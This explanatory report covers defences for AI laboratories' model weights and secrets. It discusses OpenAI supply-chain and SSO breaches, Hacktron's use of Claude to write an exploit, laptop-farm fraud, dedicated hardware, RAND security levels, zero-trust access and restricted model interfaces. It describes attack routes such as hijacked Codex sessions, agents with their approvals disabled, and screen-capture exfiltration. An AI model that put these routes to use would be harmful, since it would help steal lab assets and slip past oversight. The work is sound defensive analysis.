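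Those repositories contained OpenAI's signing certificates. Phones and computers use these certificates to check that an app comes from its stated maker, so a thief could try to use one to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It also responded to the two laptop infections by isolating the affected systems, ending the employees' sessions, replacing every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricting the release of new code.

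OpenAI reported no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. It hired an outside forensics firm, but the public has only the company's summary of the findings. The statement is more credible because OpenAI also admitted that it had already chosen settings that would have blocked the malicious package but had not yet applied them to the two devices.

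An earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, had prompted those settings. Afterwards OpenAI sped up its work on defences against poisoned packages and began introducing them in phases. One was a minimum release age, which makes the package manager ignore any version published too recently. Security companies and other users often find malware in a popular package soon after its release, so an employer that waits a few days gives others time to find it first. The rule also delays urgent security fixes unless the employer exempts them.

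OpenAI had therefore identified the risk and chosen a remedy, but at least two machines were still unprotected when the next attack came. Finding this gap would have required counting the devices that had the new settings, because a laboratory's written policy would not have revealed it.

A waiting period also doesn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the wait. The Hacker News describes an npm package called codexui-android, which let users operate Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, from a web page. The package worked as advertised and had more than 29,000 downloads a week, but for about a month it also sent users' Codex login tokens to an attacker's server each time it ran. The malicious code was not in the package's public repository, so a developer who checked there would have found nothing wrong.

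AI researchers download models as well as packages, and these can also carry malware. In May 2026, somebody posted a fake copy of an OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News, the copy reached first place in the site's trending list, with 244,000 downloads, and came with a script that installed an infostealer on Windows computers. An employer can ban games and media players from work laptops with little disruption, but banning models and code libraries would stop the research. The employer therefore has to control where models and libraries come from or run them somewhere with no access to secrets.

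### Hacktron, July 2026: an employee's account without the employee's laptop

Two months later, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security company, got into an internal OpenAI repository without touching any employee's device. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward.

On 23 July 2026 they began to examine OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software called Discourse. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) places these events in June, but the other accounts that give dates agree on July. The forum used a version of an image-processing library with a flaw that an attacker could exploit by uploading a specially made picture. Deutscher reports that the library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier.

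The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write a working attack, but it could not produce one reliable enough for the real forum. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which solved the main problem in about three hours, according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026). By the morning of 25 July, the researchers had control of the forum's server.

That got them into a help forum, where people could log in with their OpenAI accounts. A second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, let the researchers turn those logins into access to the same people's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Some of those people worked at OpenAI. Danny Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, writes that the researchers used one employee's Codex account, which was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The Hacker News writes that they took over several employees'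 accounts. Both can be true if they needed only one of the accounts to reach the code.

To prove their access without doing harm, the researchers had the employee's Codex account propose a trivial change to a documentation file. Hacktron said it took "less than 72 hours" to get from the first discovery to the repository, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report and paid the team $6,500. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also revoked the affected tokens and sessions.

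The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the repository held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no model weights, according to 张's Chinese summary of the report, *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*. Trent writes that the researchers proved their access without reading source code, but 张 says that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the files might be sensitive. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of the repository's metadata and code changes. A thief would have had no reason to stop, and a cap on large data transfers would have done little to protect algorithmic secrets.

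It was enough that the employee had once logged in to the forum; they did not have to click on or install anything. Antivirus software and a locked-down laptop could not have prevented the takeover, because the attack took place between servers. A rule that only managed devices may open internal code would have worked only if OpenAI had applied it to requests arriving through Codex. That would have been difficult, because ChatGPT and Codex are public products that have to accept logins from customers' own computers.

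Trent blames OpenAI's login design more than the forum's image flaw, and argues that a forum login should never give access to ChatGPT, Codex or GitHub. This seems right, because any other service that relied on the same login could have given an intruder the same access. Repairing the image library alone would have left the more serious weakness in place. OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, so outsiders cannot judge how many services it affected. A laboratory can limit this kind of damage by giving staff separate internal work accounts that public sites do not accept.

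The Codex connection made the stolen account much more powerful, because a coding agent linked to a private repository can read the code and propose changes on the employee's behalf. Whoever controls the account can instruct the agent, even if the employee's laptop is switched off. Researchers at Zenity Labs found a related flaw in ChatGPT's workplace agents. The Hacker News reports that an employee who clicked on one malicious link could have unknowingly created an agent with the employee's own access and with its approval steps turned off. OpenAI had fixed that flaw by 8 June 2026. The permissions of such agents therefore need as much attention as those of the staff who use them.

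The attack was also cheap. Trent puts Hacktron's AI spending at less than $3,000 for a whole campaign against software that used the same image library, including Slack's and Meta's. RAND's SL2 attacker, a lone professional, could manage that much money and labour, although the $3,000 leaves out salaries and Hacktron had started looking for flaws at AI companies some months earlier. RAND drew up its scale in 2024, before an attacker could hand this kind of work to a model. An SL2 budget now buys considerably more, so a laboratory that based its defences on the 2024 descriptions should check them again.

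Pedhapati and his colleagues chose the target and found the login flaw, and 张 notes that they used a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reserved for qualified security professionals. Pedhapati was therefore a little modest in describing them as just three ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. But criminals have substitutes. The security company ThreatDown found AI-assisted hacking accounts for sale on online forums from $800.

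According to Trent, Hacktron said only the online shopping company Shopify detected its activity during the campaign, even though the researchers had uploaded thousands of malformed images and crashed image-processing programs. OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test shortly before the break-in at OpenAI. 张 reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work after the two incidents.

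### Change Healthcare and Claude Mythos: logins from outside

Some intruders get in much more simply, by logging in with stolen credentials. This happened at Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for a large part of the American health system. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had logged in on 12 February through a portal staff used to reach their work desktops remotely, which did not require a second factor. Nine days after that login, having copied data, the criminals released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people.

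Witty said that company policy required multi-factor authentication on systems open to the internet. This portal was an exception that nobody had fixed in time, like the two OpenAI laptops without the new package settings. Because an attacker needs only one such exception, the security team has to find them all, which is easier when every remote session goes through the same entry point.

Contractors are another common exception. In 2026 outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. This is far less serious than stealing the model's weights, because the developer can still cut off the outsiders' access. But outsiders could use the same route to reach more sensitive systems. A contractor may work on a personal laptop or one that belongs to another company, so a laboratory's rules for staff devices may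 not cover it. The laboratory can issue contractors its own laptops, or keep them off systems for which it would require one.

### Are home devices the weak point?

The LastPass engineer's desktop and the Disney employee's home computer were weak points, but a laboratory is not necessarily safe once it has removed such machines from the path to its secrets. The table shows how some common controls would have affected the break-ins in this section, assuming the employer had fully enforced them.

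| Control | CircleCI | Safe{Wallet} | OpenAI (TanStack) | OpenAI (Hacktron) | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company systems accept only managed devices | Stops the copied cookie if the server checks every request | Stops copied tokens, but not malware acting from the laptop | No effect | Works only if it covers Codex | Probably stops it |
| Multi-factor login | Already in use; the cookie bypassed it | Already in use; the tokens bypassed it | No effect | Little effect, since the flaw gave access to accounts without a normal login | Probably stops it |
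| Waiting period for new packages | No known effect | Little effect, since the developer downloaded the program directly | Stops it, according to OpenAI | No effect | No effect |
| Second person approves sensitive actions | Could stop the creation of production tokens | Could stop the change to the web page | Little effect on stolen credentials | Stops bad code changes, but not reading | Little effect |

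Allowing access only from managed devices again works fairly well, particularly against thieves who copy a session token and use it on their own computers. It works much worse if the intruder stays on the managed laptop or gets into an account through a server. These cases, like the earlier ones, were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each route is.

Working at home and working on a personal device are also separate risks. The malware attacks on the CircleCI engineer and the Safe developer would have worked in much the same way whether the two were at home or in an office. An office network might have blocked the malware's connection to its operator, but a company VPN with the same filters can do that for a laptop at home. Bringing every employee into the office would not have kept the poisoned TanStack package off OpenAI's machines or stopped Hacktron.

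In most of these break-ins, the intruder obtained a working session or credentials belonging to someone with broad access. These can be stolen from places other than a home computer, and the damage depends on what they give access to. CircleCI's engineer could create tokens for production systems, and the intruder stole customers' secrets. The OpenAI employee's Codex account could open a repository full of algorithmic secrets, but the repository did not contain the model weights.

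## Issuing dedicated hardware

A laboratory's staff need logged-in sessions and credentials to do their work, but the laboratory can choose which computers hold them. The cheapest option is to let employees use their own machines with some company software added. The most expensive is to give everyone with access to model weights a second computer used only for working with them.

### Six kinds of work computer

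The table lists six arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest. It assumes that the company's servers check what kind of computer is connecting and refuse the wrong kind. Without that check, a good laptop protects very little, as the LastPass break-in showed.

| Work computer | What malware on the employee's other computers can still do | How an intruder can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Personal device with management software | Spread to it through shared files, synced accounts or the home network | Anything the employee or a relative installs |
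| Managed laptop | Collect work passwords that a browser has synced to a private account | Anything the employee installs, including poisoned packages |
| Managed laptop that runs only approved programs | The same as for any managed laptop | Scripts and packages that approved tools run |
| Virtual desktop | Record and control the session, if the employee opens it from one of them | Malicious files or packages inside the virtual desktop |
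| Stripped-down laptop of the Chromebook kind | Collect passwords typed on them, which no longer suffice for a login | Malicious browser extensions and flaws in the browser |
| Second, dedicated device for weight access | Read the employee's chat, email or code if they hold it, but not reach the weights | Tampering before delivery, or a compromised update |

Management software on a personal device can check that the disk is encrypted and the updates are current, and can erase company files when the employee leaves. However, the employee usually remains the administrator and can install anything. The fake art program that Disney's employee downloaded would probably have run on a computer managed this way, since his antivirus program had missed it.

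A managed laptop is better than a personal one mainly because the employer can stop users from installing their own software, though many employers don't. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* distinguishes enterprise, specialised and privileged devices. Users may install their own applications on an enterprise device but not on a specialised one, where they also lack administrator rights.

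An employer can go further by maintaining a list of approved programs. Before starting any program, the operating system checks its digital signature or fingerprint against the list and blocks it if there is no match. This would probably have blocked the disk image that CircleCI told its customers to look for. It would have given less protection to the Safe developer, who ran a malicious Python program. Developers need Python on their lists, and once Python is approved, it can run any script unless the employer controls scripts as well.

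AI research makes it harder to limit a laptop to approved programs. RAND asks for strict approved-program lists at SL4, but expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code. Securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. Coding agents make the list harder still to maintain because they write and run new scripts all day. The practical answer is to keep the list strict on the laptop and run research code on a remote development machine that holds no weights. That machine then needs other defences, such as the waiting period for new packages that OpenAI was rolling out in 2026.

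A stripped-down laptop suits this division of work. A Chromebook verifies its operating system at every start, and nearly everything the user does happens in the browser, which leaves little local software for malware to infect. The researcher edits code through a web page while the code runs elsewhere. Malicious browser extensions are the obvious remaining risk, so the employer also has to approve which extensions can be installed.

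### What a virtual desktop leaves exposed

A virtual desktop is a computer in a data centre that the employee operates through a window on another machine. Files and programs stay in the data centre, which sends the employee an image of the screen and receives their keystrokes and mouse movements.

Encryption protects keystrokes and screen images in transit, but not on the employee's home computer. Each keystroke passes through that computer's operating system before the remote-desktop program encrypts it, and the program must decrypt the screen images before the monitor can show them. Malware on the home computer can therefore record both. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, warns of keyloggers and screen capture in remote desktop sessions. It says that a trusted operating environment on the user's local computer can reduce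 the keylogging risk.

Once the employee has logged in, malware can also send its own keystrokes into the window to open a command line and start a job. The data centre treats these keystrokes as the employee's.

Stealing weights by recording a screen is slow. An intruder who displays a file as patterns of black and white squares, each four pixels wide, on an ordinary high-definition screen and records ten patterns a second can copy about 160 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than two months of continuous recording. But a single screenshot may be enough to steal an algorithmic insight. A virtual desktop opened from an infected computer therefore gives decent protection against bulk copying if the employer also blocks file transfer and the shared clipboard, but almost no protection against an intruder reading what is on the screen.

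Its place in the table therefore depends on the machine used to open it. It is weaker than an ordinary managed laptop if employees can open it from any home computer, but combining it with a stripped-down laptop is stronger than using either alone, because the laptop holds no files and little can infect it.

### What RAND requires of devices

At SL3, RAND calls for "dedicated devices", meaning that machines storing weights, or information critical to the weights' security such as encryption keys, must not also run less secure applications. This mostly concerns servers, since SL2 already bans weights from laptops. It would cover an administrator's laptop only if the laptop held such information.

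Several other SL3 measures do apply to staff computers. A device must meet the security policy before it can join the company network, and personal phones must meet a similar policy or stay off it. Software should enforce rules wherever possible, for example by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices. Staff devices must install critical security updates within two days or lose access. At SL2, the deadline for security updates is seven days.

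At SL4, RAND wants every device with sensitive access to expose far less to attack than a standard operating system does. Its examples are Chromebooks and QubesOS, a system that keeps tasks in separate compartments. A simple machine also produces so little routine activity that the security team can investigate anything odd. The network must automatically verify each device before admitting it, and the team must keep looking for signs of compromise. RAND also asks for audits of the code inside the hardware, and in 2024 it found a large gap in this area for network cards and graphics chips.

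These are parts of a much longer list. A laboratory that buys Chromebooks does not reach SL4 if its researchers can still use them to open a whole checkpoint.

### The privileged access workstation

The strongest option in the table is already established outside AI as the privileged access workstation, a computer that administrators use only for their most sensitive work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dedicated, hardened workstations for administrative work, and the European standards body ETSI has published a detailed, vendor-neutral specification in three parts. ETSI wrote it first for telecoms companies but intends it for any industry.

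Under ETSI's *TS 103 994-1* (2024), the device must be a physical computer with a hardware security chip. It must run only approved programs and log attempts to run others. It has no direct access to email or messaging and can reach only the internet services it needs, such as the one that delivers its security settings. Its user logs in with a hardware-based second factor and credentials separate from the ordinary company login. Removable drives are off by default. ETSI recommends installing critical updates within 14 days. This is lax compared with RAND's two days, but a machine that cannot open a web page or an email attachment gives an attacker fewer chances to use an unpatched flaw.

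ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Privileged Access Workstations; Part 2*, published in July 2025, explains the reasoning behind a second machine. A well-protected computer may connect to less trusted systems ("browsing down"), but a less trusted computer must never open a more trusted system ("browsing up"). A VPN or an intermediate server does not make browsing up safe, because an intruder on an ordinary work laptop can use either one just as the employee does. ETSI concludes that standard corporate laptops, even hardened ones, are unsuitable for privileged work because people also need them for email, chat and the web.

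That rules out the common shortcut of opening a "secure" session in a window on an everyday laptop. The reverse is sound, where staff work on a locked-down physical machine and use email through a remote window on it.

Vendors are more flexible than ETSI. Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests a hosted virtual desktop when physical machines are too expensive. ETSI's stricter rule is better for protecting weights, because a hosted workstation is only as safe as the computer used to open it, and securing that computer costs most of the money saved.

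A laboratory does not need to give everyone a privileged access workstation. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026) reserves them mainly for access that could bypass security controls, expose sensitive data or cause severe damage. In a laboratory, the people with such access are the administrators of single sign-on, weight storage and encryption keys, and any researchers who can run their own code against the weights. At SL3, RAND would limit that last kind of access to 100 people. The other researchers still handle algorithmic insights, and a stripped-down or tightly managed laptop is the realistic choice for them.

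### Security keys and device-bound credentials

A physical security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that stores secret numbers. When an employee registers it with a service, the key creates a pair of matching numbers. The service stores the public number, and the private one never leaves the key.

At each login, the service sends a fresh random challenge. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, the employee touches the key, and the key signs the result with the private number. The service checks the signature with the public number. Because the signature covers the site's address, one made for a fake login page fails on the real one. At SL2, RAND requires such a key for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than about 60 seconds after the last check.

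A key does not protect the session token that the browser keeps after login, but device-bound credentials do, by repeating the exchange in the background. At login, the laptop's security chip creates its own pair of numbers, and the service records the public one and issues a token that lasts only minutes. To renew the token, the browser must get the chip to sign a new challenge. A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it. Google has built such a scheme into Chrome, but each service has to support it. If a service does not, an employer can put it behind a gateway that checks the laptop's certificate on every connection.

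| What the intruder has | Physical security key | Device-bound session |
|---|---|---|
| A typed password, as at LastPass | Useless without the key | No effect |
| A code relayed from a fake login page | There is no code to relay | No effect |
| A "trusted device" cookie, as at LastPass | Useless if no cookie can replace the key | Useless if the service binds this cookie too |
| A copied browser session, as at Disney and CircleCI | Still works | Useless within minutes |
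| Cloud tokens copied from a developer's tools, as at Safe | Still work until they expire | Usually still work, because many such tools do not bind them |
| Malware acting on the employee's laptop | Works between touches | Works |

The two measures protect at different times, so a laboratory needs both. Command-line credentials need particular attention because researchers use them constantly. Some can be kept in hardware. For example, OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, can store its login keys on a physical security key. For the rest, the employer has to rely on making them expire quickly and refusing connections from outside its own network.

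Employees also lose keys. If the help desk registers a new key for anyone who phones with a plausible story, an intruder can get their own key registered. Giving each employee two keys at the start makes calls about lost keys rarer, so the help desk can insist on seeing the caller's face and identity document.

### Browser profiles, tunnels and home routers

Each browser profile keeps its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions. Separate work and private profiles prevent the kind of accident that probably exposed Okta's service account, especially if the employer blocks private profiles on work laptops. Separate profiles don't stop malware, which can read the files of every profile belonging to the same user.

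An always-on tunnel is a VPN that the employee cannot switch off. NIST (2009), the US standards institute, notes that an employer can use such a tunnel to limit which systems the device contacts. If all traffic must use it, the company can also apply its office filters at home and refuse sessions that don't come through the tunnel, which would have hindered CircleCI's intruder. Many employers let video calls bypass the tunnel to save bandwidth, but each exception also gives malware a route out.

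An employer can also supply a home router. The employer installs updates, sets a strong password and keeps the work laptop on a separate network from the family's televisions and games consoles. This protects against an infected desktop in the next room and most tampering with name lookups, but not against malware on the laptop itself. The router adds fairly little if the laptop already uses an always-on tunnel and refuses incoming connections, so it makes most sense for the few people with privileged access. It should carry only work traffic, since the employer has no good reason to handle the family's.

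### How staff end up on the wrong machine

Suppose a researcher gets an error message she doesn't understand on a dedicated device that has no chat. To ask her colleagues about it, she can retype forty lines on her other laptop or photograph the screen with her phone. Most people will take the photograph, which leaves a picture of a sensitive system on a private phone.

ETSI warns that users are likely to find workarounds if a workstation does not meet their needs. It tells employers to watch how people work instead of relying on official procedures or on what users say they want. In this case the remedy is a supervised way to move text between the two machines. ETSI's version requires a login, scans the contents, logs each transfer and sends data only to preset destinations. ETSI also prefers simple formats to Word or PDF files, because malicious code is easier to hide in those.

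Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* recommends installing every tool staff need for the work, so that they are not tempted to use another computer. It also recommends blocking connections to the servers from any other machine. Blocking those connections matters more, since rules alone did not stop Nghia Pho from taking classified material home from the NSA.

A rollout can take months, during which the old laptops still work. Attackers can exploit this period, as they did with two unprotected OpenAI devices in May 2026. An employer can shorten it by starting with the people who have the most access and setting a date after which the servers refuse old machines. ETSI also insists on new, clean computers from a trusted supplier, because an infected laptop may stay infected even after it is locked down.

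When employees travel, hotel and airport Wi-Fi usually requires them to open a local web page before it allows any other connection, and a locked-down laptop should refuse to open that page. ETSI forbids an exception and recommends using a company phone or mobile hotspot instead. Border officers may also pressure travelers to unlock their devices, and RAND cites an American NASA scientist who was detained until he unlocked his phone. A dedicated device is safest left at home, with its access suspended until the employee returns.

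Slow repairs, like missing chat, tempt people to work around the dedicated hardware. If a dedicated laptop breaks two days before a deadline and a replacement takes a week, a manager will ask for an exception. Keeping spare machines ready for use is better than granting one. A laptop that has been at an outside repair shop should not go back to sensitive work. Staff must be able to report a lost machine without fear of blame, as RAND requires at SL2, so that the employer can disable it quickly.

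### Laptop farms

All of these controls check the computer without confirming that its user is the person the company hired. ETSI acknowledges that privileged access workstations do not by themselves stop insiders. North Korea has exploited this gap on a large scale.

In this scheme, a North Korean IT worker, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job using an American's stolen identity and passes the video interviews. The employer ships a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. An accomplice in the United States receives the laptop, connects it to the home internet and sets it up so the worker can operate it from abroad. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

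Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and defrauded 309 US companies, among them an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. Investigators searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, which Chapman had labelled with the company and false identity for each. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The scheme brought in more than $17 million over about three years. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

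Operators can control the laptop from abroad through software or hardware. Prosecutors who charged Matthew Knoot of Nashville in August 2024 said he had installed remote-desktop programs on company laptops without permission. Allowing only approved programs to run stops this. In a case against a New Jersey group, announced in June 2025, prosecutors described hardware switches. These plug into the laptop's video and USB ports and send the screen image and keystrokes over the internet. The laptop detects an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so there is no unapproved program to block.

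The laptop is genuine, fully updated and in the right country. Its certificate is valid, and its tokens never leave it. A physical security key is something of an obstacle, because somebody has to touch it. An accomplice with 90 laptops could hardly keep up under RAND's 60-second rule, but one with a single laptop from an AI laboratory could stay beside it all day to touch the key.

Most of these workers seem to have wanted salaries, which finance the North Korean government, but some also took data. The New Jersey prosecutors said that a worker abroad had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence company that develops AI-powered equipment. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied companies' code repositories to private accounts and had demanded money to keep stolen code secret. An impostor at an AI laboratory could take algorithmic insights in the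 same way.

AI companies are already targets. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and that it expects more of them. The quoted passage does not name North Korea or say whether any applicant got a job. Anthropic also warns in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

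### Checks at hiring and delivery

Remote checks have a poor record of catching impostors. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean applicant after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant had stolen a real person's identity. The applicant had also used AI to alter a stock photograph. KnowBe4 noticed only because malware began loading on the Mac it had sent the new hire soon after the machine arrived. Its security team isolated the Mac within about half an hour, and the company said it had lost no data, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

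The best way to check a new employee's identity is to meet them, and the FBI advises employers to do as much of the hiring as they can in person. A laboratory that pays researchers very high salaries can afford a flight. On the same visit, it can compare the employee's face with an identity document, then hand over the laptop and register the security keys. If it has to send the laptop, it can use a collection point that checks identification, as KnowBe4 later suggested. If it receives a last-minute request for a different delivery address, it should hold the shipment until somebody has investigated. Contractors supplied by staffing agencies need the same checks, because the agency may have checked them only by one video call.

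Identity checks do not catch an employee who applies under his real name and then has someone else do the work. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, showed his own driving licence and passport in a video interview for a software job on a US government contract. He then installed remote-access software on the company laptop so that a man in Shenyang, China, could do the work. Vong admitted obtaining jobs at 13 companies in this way. Meeting him in person might not have exposed him either, unless the employer had asked him to write code. Such an arrangement would be hard to sustain if the employee regularly had to work in the office, where he would have to explain and continue his recent work. Between office days, the laboratory relies on monitoring and on limiting new employees' access.

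### What the hardware costs

The equipment is cheap by the standards of AI development. At ordinary US prices, a physical security key costs roughly $30 to $60, a business Chromebook $400 to $1,000, and a managed business laptop $1,000 to $2,000, though powerful developer models cost more. A mobile hotspot or small business router adds $100 to $300. Device-management software usually costs several dollars per machine each month, and a virtual desktop costs from about $30 to well over $100 a month.

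A dedicated set with a $1,500 laptop, two $50 security keys and a $150 hotspot costs $1,750. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights. Equipping all of them would cost $175,000, less than 0.25% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Spare machines and the staff to run the system would multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small. The larger burden is lost research time, which depends on how often people have to switch machines.

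## Limiting what a remote session can reach and send out

Dedicated laptops and careful hiring make a compromised device less likely, but a laboratory with hundreds of researchers should assume that it already has one. If malware is running on a researcher's work laptop at home, then once she has touched her security key and logged in, an intruder can do anything through her session that she can. The weights stay safe only if her session can't read them or can't send them anywhere.

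### How many people need access

A laboratory can start by reducing the number of accounts worth hijacking. If each person with access to the weights had a 1% chance per year of losing control of their session, independently of everyone else, then with 1,000 such people at least one hijacking a year would be almost certain. The chance would be 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is made up, but a modest cut to a long list may achieve very little, since in this example going from 1,000 people to 500 only lowers the chance to 99%.

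The calculation also assumes that attackers choose staff at random. An intelligence service would find out who has access and target those people. Giving fewer people access reduces the number of targets, but compromising one is still enough. At LastPass, four engineers had the key to the backups, and the intruder got it from one of them.

At SL3, RAND caps the number of people who may have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code against the weights, and only if the system limits what the code can send out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies.

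RAND's experts disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and RAND does not say how many took each side. It suggests narrowing the disagreement by letting most researchers use the weights through a restricted interface instead of opening the files.

The dispute then depends on what researchers need to do. A cap of 30 people would stop much of a large laboratory's research if finding a fault in a training run means opening the checkpoint. But if researchers can answer the same questions through an interface, hundreds of people can work on the model while a few engineers look after the files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Google DeepMind's approach as limiting the number of people who can access weights "unilaterally", which leaves room for others whose access depends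 on a colleague's approval.

Any count of people with access should include those who do no research, whom a laboratory's official list could omit. Experts told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give somebody in operations, the legal department or law enforcement emergency access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. These accounts bypass many of the other defences, and some of the people who hold them know little about computers.

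### Access that expires

A researcher who needed a checkpoint in March may not need it in June, but many companies leave the permission in place. With time-limited access, she requests one checkpoint and gets permission that expires automatically after perhaps four hours. If she does this once a week, her account can read the weights for 4 of a week's 168 hours, or about 2% of the time.

An intruder who copies her session token at a random moment will therefore probably find no access open, but malware on her laptop can wait for her next request. Expiry is thus much better protection against a stolen token than against an infected laptop. Safe{Wallet} made its staff log in again every 12 hours, and the intruders still kept their access for about two weeks.

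Under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), permission to access model weights expires automatically, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that might substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic adds that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. RAND's SL3 likewise allows nobody permanent access.

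Training runs complicate this because they can last for weeks. The job scheduler can give each run its own identity, which can read only the checkpoint that run needs and expires when the run ends. If the run inherits all of the researcher's permissions, an intruder can start a job during her four hours of access and leave it running for days.

### Checking every request

A traditional company network checks people at its edge, such as when they connect through the VPN, and its internal services then largely trust them. With zero-trust access, each service checks every request, whether it comes from a desk in the office or a hotel room.

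When the researcher asks to open a checkpoint, her request goes to a gateway in front of the storage system. The gateway checks her session token and requires the laptop to prove, with a secret held in its security chip, that it is a managed device. It also checks that the laptop has its latest updates, that the request came through an approved network, and that she has current permission for this particular checkpoint. If any check fails, the gateway rejects the request, even if it accepted one from her a minute earlier.

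RAND measures progress toward zero trust with a four-stage model from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. RAND asks for the "Traditional" stage at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3 and "Optimal" at SL4. The early stages involve a lot of manual work, so a company can truthfully say it follows a zero-trust model while most of its services check very little.

These checks would have stopped CircleCI's intruder, who used a copied cookie on another machine. Anthropic, for example, lets only company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved log in to systems containing weights, and its sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even when the credentials are valid. The company says it aims to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own equipment.

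Malware on the researcher's own laptop still passes every one of these checks.

### A second person's approval

An intruder who takes over one employee's session will find it harder to reach the model weights if access requires two people. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request.

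Requiring approval helps only if the approver can check something the intruder cannot fake. Malware on the researcher's laptop can read her messages and write a justification that fits her current project. An approver who sees "debugging last night's run" has no reason to refuse. A short call to the researcher would expose the fraud, as long as the approver doesn't arrange it through the chat account the intruder controls.

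The number of approval requests is another problem. If 100 researchers each make two requests a day, somebody has to judge 200 requests, nearly all of them legitimate. Anthropic's staff do a related task when they use an AI coding agent that asks for approval before running unfamiliar commands. Anthropic reports that their review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers so rarely see anything malicious. People may take more care when approving access to weights, which is more serious. Still, a laboratory that asks for approvals all day should expect reviewers to become less careful, so it should require approval only for rare actions such as copying a full checkpoint.

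RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3, and warns about ways around the rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the underlying files. Copying the full weights, for example for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait, for example for 24 hours. The delay is meant to give other engineers a chance to notice a change made by an intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops and used one to approve the other's change overnight. A similar delay might have exposed the false page at Safe{Wallet}, if somebody had looked.

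### Running jobs without handing over the weights

All these measures still let someone open the files. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff be barred from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff would have to work through an interface that makes copying hard.

One version offers a fixed set of functions that the security team has examined. A researcher can ask the model a question by sending text, and she gets text back. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, uses two functions. One passes her input through the model and returns the result of the last layer. The other takes the correction to that result and works backwards through the model. She can train the model without seeing its weights.

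Such functions are easy to get wrong. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has the whole model. RAND gives a subtler example involving the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. If researchers can supply any formula and see the resulting score, one of them can write a formula that reveals the weights.

The other version lets researchers run any code they like beside the weights but restricts what comes out. In RAND's example, a server has one channel that accepts code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is enough for figures, error messages and a few small graphs. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 570 years to leave. (RAND also accepts an isolated network that staff use on site.)

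Research tools that open the full weights meet none of these conditions. The version with restricted output suits debugging and similar work better, since researchers can move most of their tools to the server, but they have to stop downloading large files of intermediate results.

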